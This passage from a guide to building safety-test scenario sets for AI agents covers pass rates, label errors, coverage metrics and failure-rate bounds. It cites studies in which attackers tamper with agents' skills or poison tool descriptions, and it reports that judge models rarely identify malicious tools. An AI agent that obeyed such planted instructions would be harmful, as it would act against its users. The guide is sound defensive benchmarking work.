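An array with 100% pairwise coverage before filtering therefore has about 73% afterward. The developer can retry the failed rows, but the effort depends on each cell's pass rate, which is hard to infer from an average. The overall rate would also be 52% if 84% of cells had a pass rate of 60% and the other 16% had a rate of only 10%.

| | 60% pass rate | 10% pass rate |
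|---|---|---|
| Average attempts until the first accepted scenario | 1.7 | 10 |
| Chance of an accepted scenario within three attempts | 94% | 27% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | 4 | 29 |
| Average attempts for three accepted scenarios | 5 | 30 |

Giving every cell the same small number of attempts would fill nearly all the easy cells and leave most of the hard ones empty. A better approach is to set one limit on attempts for the whole project and use the remaining attempts on empty cells, starting with the worst. Getting three accepted scenarios for each of the 145 worst cells in the pruned grid would take about 725 attempts at a pass rate of 60%, and about 4,350 at 10%.

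A developer can also avoid some losses by reviewing the trajectories that model judges disagree on instead of deleting them. For an earlier version of ATBench with 500 trajectories, the AgentDoG researchers had four models from different families judge whether each trajectory was safe. The models disagreed on 227 of them. Keeping only the unanimous cases would have removed 45% of the set, and perhaps a larger share of its unusual scenarios. The researchers instead gave each disputed trajectory to two human reviewers.

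### Finding out why a cell stays empty

For each attempt, the developer should log the planned cell, the model that wrote the scenario, any check the scenario failed and why, and the cell it would fit instead. Most cells will have too few attempts for a reliable pass rate. Even a cell with a 60% pass rate will have its first three scenarios rejected 6% of the time. The developer can get steadier figures by combining attempts from cells that share a level or a pair of levels, and from the worst cells as a group.

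A long run of rejections doesn't prove that a cell is incoherent. After 29 failures in a row, the true pass rate could still be almost 10%. The logged reasons for rejection are more useful than the number of rejections.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers keep pointing to the same clash between levels | the cell is incoherent | check the clash against the definitions, then forbid the combination |
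| The planner keeps asking for a tool that doesn't exist | the environment is too limited | add a simulated tool or choose another task |
| The model declines, or softens the ending | the model won't write it | use another model or a human writer |
| Tool calls are malformed or steps are missing | the model can't manage the length | write the scenario in shorter parts |
| The scenario is sound but fits a neighbouring cell | the instructions are vague | sharpen the definition and add an example |

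Choosing a more suitable task can solve the second problem without any new tools. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built the 155 test cases in *SkillSafetyBench* from 47 existing tasks. In each case, an attacker has tampered with an agent's skills (packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of work) or with the files around them. The researchers matched each attack to a task that could plausibly contain it. For example, an attack on the code that loads a page suits a task that builds an interactive web chart, and a false reference suits a task that checks citations. They also tried the attacks on strong agents and were prepared to redesign any of their six risk domains in which no attack worked, rather than conclude that the danger was impossible.

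If changing the model and the task doesn't help, a specialist should try to write the scenario. As in pruning before generation, the developer should forbid the combination only if the specialist can say which levels clash. If the specialist can neither write the scenario nor find a clash, the developer should keep the cell listed as empty and unexplained.

### Accepted scenarios in the wrong cell

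A scenario can pass every automatic check and still have the wrong label. After ATBench's filters had compared each trajectory with its labels, five reviewers read the whole set. They changed the verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for only five of the 1,000 trajectories, but Li and colleagues report 165 corrections to other labels, spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. Of these, 64 concerned the risk source, 67 the failure mode and 34 the harm. About a quarter of the unsafe trajectories had therefore passed the filters with the wrong combination of source, failure mode and harm.

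Between 64 and 98 of the 497 trajectories (13% to 20%) had a wrong source or harm, depending on how often both were wrong in the same trajectory. If the same share of the 86 surviving rows in the 165-row array had such an error, only 69 to 75 of the 165 planned source-harm pairs would have the scenario that the developer intended.

If their errors were independent, the three students who labelled 50 of the corrected trajectories would get all three labels right only about 48% of the time, as calculated earlier. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because errors seem to cluster in the same trajectories. In the full audit, reviewers found errors in 129 trajectories, while independent errors would have affected about 148. But the students' figure can't exceed 67.3%, their agreement on failure mode alone.

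Such errors can make the count for a rare cell almost meaningless. Suppose three scenarios belong to a cell and one annotator labels the whole set. With a 48% chance of recognising each one, the annotator would find 1.4 of them on average and miss all three 14% of the time. Suppose another 300 scenarios differ from this cell by a single label, and the annotator wrongly assigns 2% of them to it. The annotator would then count about seven scenarios in the cell, of which only one or two belong there. Six wrongly assigned scenarios would hardly matter in a common cell with a hundred scenarios.

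Language models aren't yet a good replacement for the annotator. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the labels of unsafe trajectories from the full lists, it chose the right source in 33.6% of cases, the right harm in 30.2% and the right failure mode in 13.5%. They also compared four models on each category. When the source was a malicious tool, AgentDoG's guard model identified it in 24% of cases, and the other three almost never did. In one example with a poisoned tool description, most models chose a more familiar source, such as unreliable information. A developer who let these models relabel the set would move scenarios out of rare cells into common ones. The infusion-pump cell could end up empty even though someone had written a good scenario for it.

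Telling whether a scenario is in the right category appears to be easier. SkillSafetyBench sorts its 155 cases into six risk domains and 30 categories, and Jin and colleagues used two judge models to check the placement. On average, the judges supported the domain in 97.1% of cases and the narrower category in 90.6%. Their verdicts on the category matched in 95.5% of cases. These percentages imply that one judge rejected the category in 14 cases and the other in 15, with at least 11 cases in common.

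A developer should reread cases like those 11 first, since two objections are stronger evidence than one. Three human experts also reviewed every case, including its place in the taxonomy. Checking placement matters in a small benchmark because each category has only four to seven cases, so one misplaced case can be a quarter of its category.

Realism ratings can't replace these checks, because a realistic scenario can still be in the wrong cell. Three students rated the realism of 50 ATBench trajectories at an average of 4.09 out of 5, but a few rare cells could still contain poor scenarios despite a high overall average. The students' individual averages for the plausibility of the attack ranged from 3.86 to 4.30, so whether an unusual scenario passes a strict cut-off could depend on who rated it.

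### Measuring the coverage that remains

Once the labels are correct, the developer can count what the set contains. For combinations of t levels from different axes, the usual measure is

coverage = different coherent combinations present ÷ all coherent combinations.

This gives the share of pairs when t = 2, of triples when t = 3, and of whole cells when t = 4, since the worked grid has four axes. After pruning, the grid has 367 coherent pairs, 1,524 triples and 2,030 cells. The worst cells should be reported on a separate line, with 145 as the denominator.

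The developer should calculate each share twice, once for the planned rows and once for the accepted scenarios. The next table shows both results for the 165-row array, with one attempt per row and a pass rate of 52%. Like the earlier table, it uses the full grid and treats every cell as coherent.

| Measure | Planned | Left after filtering, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, out of 388 | 388 (100%) | 283 (73%) |
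| Triples, out of 1,710 | 660 (39%) | 343 (20%) |
| Cells, out of 2,475 | 165 (6.7%) | 86 (3.5%) |
| Worst cells, out of 165 | 11 (6.7%) | 6 (3.5%) |

The share of triples may be the most informative of these figures. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared how well measures of this kind predicted the share of faults a test suite would find, using more than 270,000 suites for eight open-source programs. Plain combination coverage ranked first, and it worked best for triples. Coverage of single levels and pairs soon approaches 100%, so it can't distinguish good suites from better ones. Combinations of four or more levels are so numerous that every suite covers only a small part of them.

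Even for triples, coverage explained only about 59% of the variation in faults found, averaged over all the test set-ups. The figure ranged from almost nothing for some versions of the compression program gzip to about 95% for one version of the search tool grep. A weighted mix of several strengths did about as well, at 60%. Part of the relationship may reflect the length of the suites, which ranged from 2 to 50 tests, because longer suites tend to cover more combinations and find more faults. None of the programs was an AI agent, so a developer can use these results to choose a measure but not to predict how safe an agent will be.

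Qin and colleagues also describe two measures that Kuhn and his colleagues developed for software tests. The first is the share of axis pairs for which every combination of levels is present. The second is the share for which at least a chosen fraction of the combinations is present. With a threshold of 75%, the filtered array would score five out of six, or 83%, on the second measure. Only the source and harm pair fails, with 79 combinations missing. A single score does not show this, so the developer should publish the coverage of each axis pair separately, as in the first table of this section.

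The number of coherent cells needs to be checked as carefully as the number filled. Coverage should exclude incoherent cells, since nobody can fill them, but a developer can also raise the score by declaring cells incoherent after failing to fill them. Suppose the accepted scenarios cover 1,500 of the 2,030 coherent cells, or 74%. If the developer then reclassifies 300 of the empty cells as incoherent, coverage rises to 87% without any new scenarios. The effect can be larger in a small group. If 80 of the 145 worst cells are filled, coverage is 55%, and reclassifying 50 of the empty ones would raise it to 84%.

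Some of those removals may be correct, because generation reveals contradictions that a group missed when it judged the levels. To allow for this, the developer can set the list of coherent cells before generation starts, then report coverage against both the original and revised lists, with a reason for each cell removed.

### Presence is not enough

All of these measures count a cell as covered if it has at least one scenario. One scenario may be enough to show that the set includes a danger, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent handles that danger.

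If an agent completes n independent test runs of a cell without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After one successful run, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. After 20 straight successes, it could be as high as 13.9%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Running each of the 145 worst cells 59 times would take 8,555 runs.

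Combining cells gives a tighter upper limit, but only on the average failure rate across them. If the agent passes 20 runs in each of the 145 cells, that makes 2,900 runs without a failure, and the average failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. One of the cells could still have a failure rate of 13.9%, since this would raise the average by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer who can't do 59 runs for each of the worst cells should at least do them for the few where a failure would do the most damage.

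The formula applies only to testing. In a training set, the accepted scenarios may need balancing again once the labels have changed.

### A release checklist

Before releasing a scenario set, the developer should:

1. Fix the list of coherent cells before generation, and give a reason for every cell removed later.
2. Publish the pass rate for each level and for the worst cells, as well as the overall rate.
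3. Have a person label every scenario planned for a worst cell, and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the planned labels.
4. Correct the labels, count the cells again and retry the empty ones.
5. Report the coverage of pairs, triples and cells before and after filtering, with the worst cells on a separate line.
6. List every worst cell that is still empty, with the number of attempts and the likely cause.
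7. For each cell used in testing, give the number of runs, the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate.
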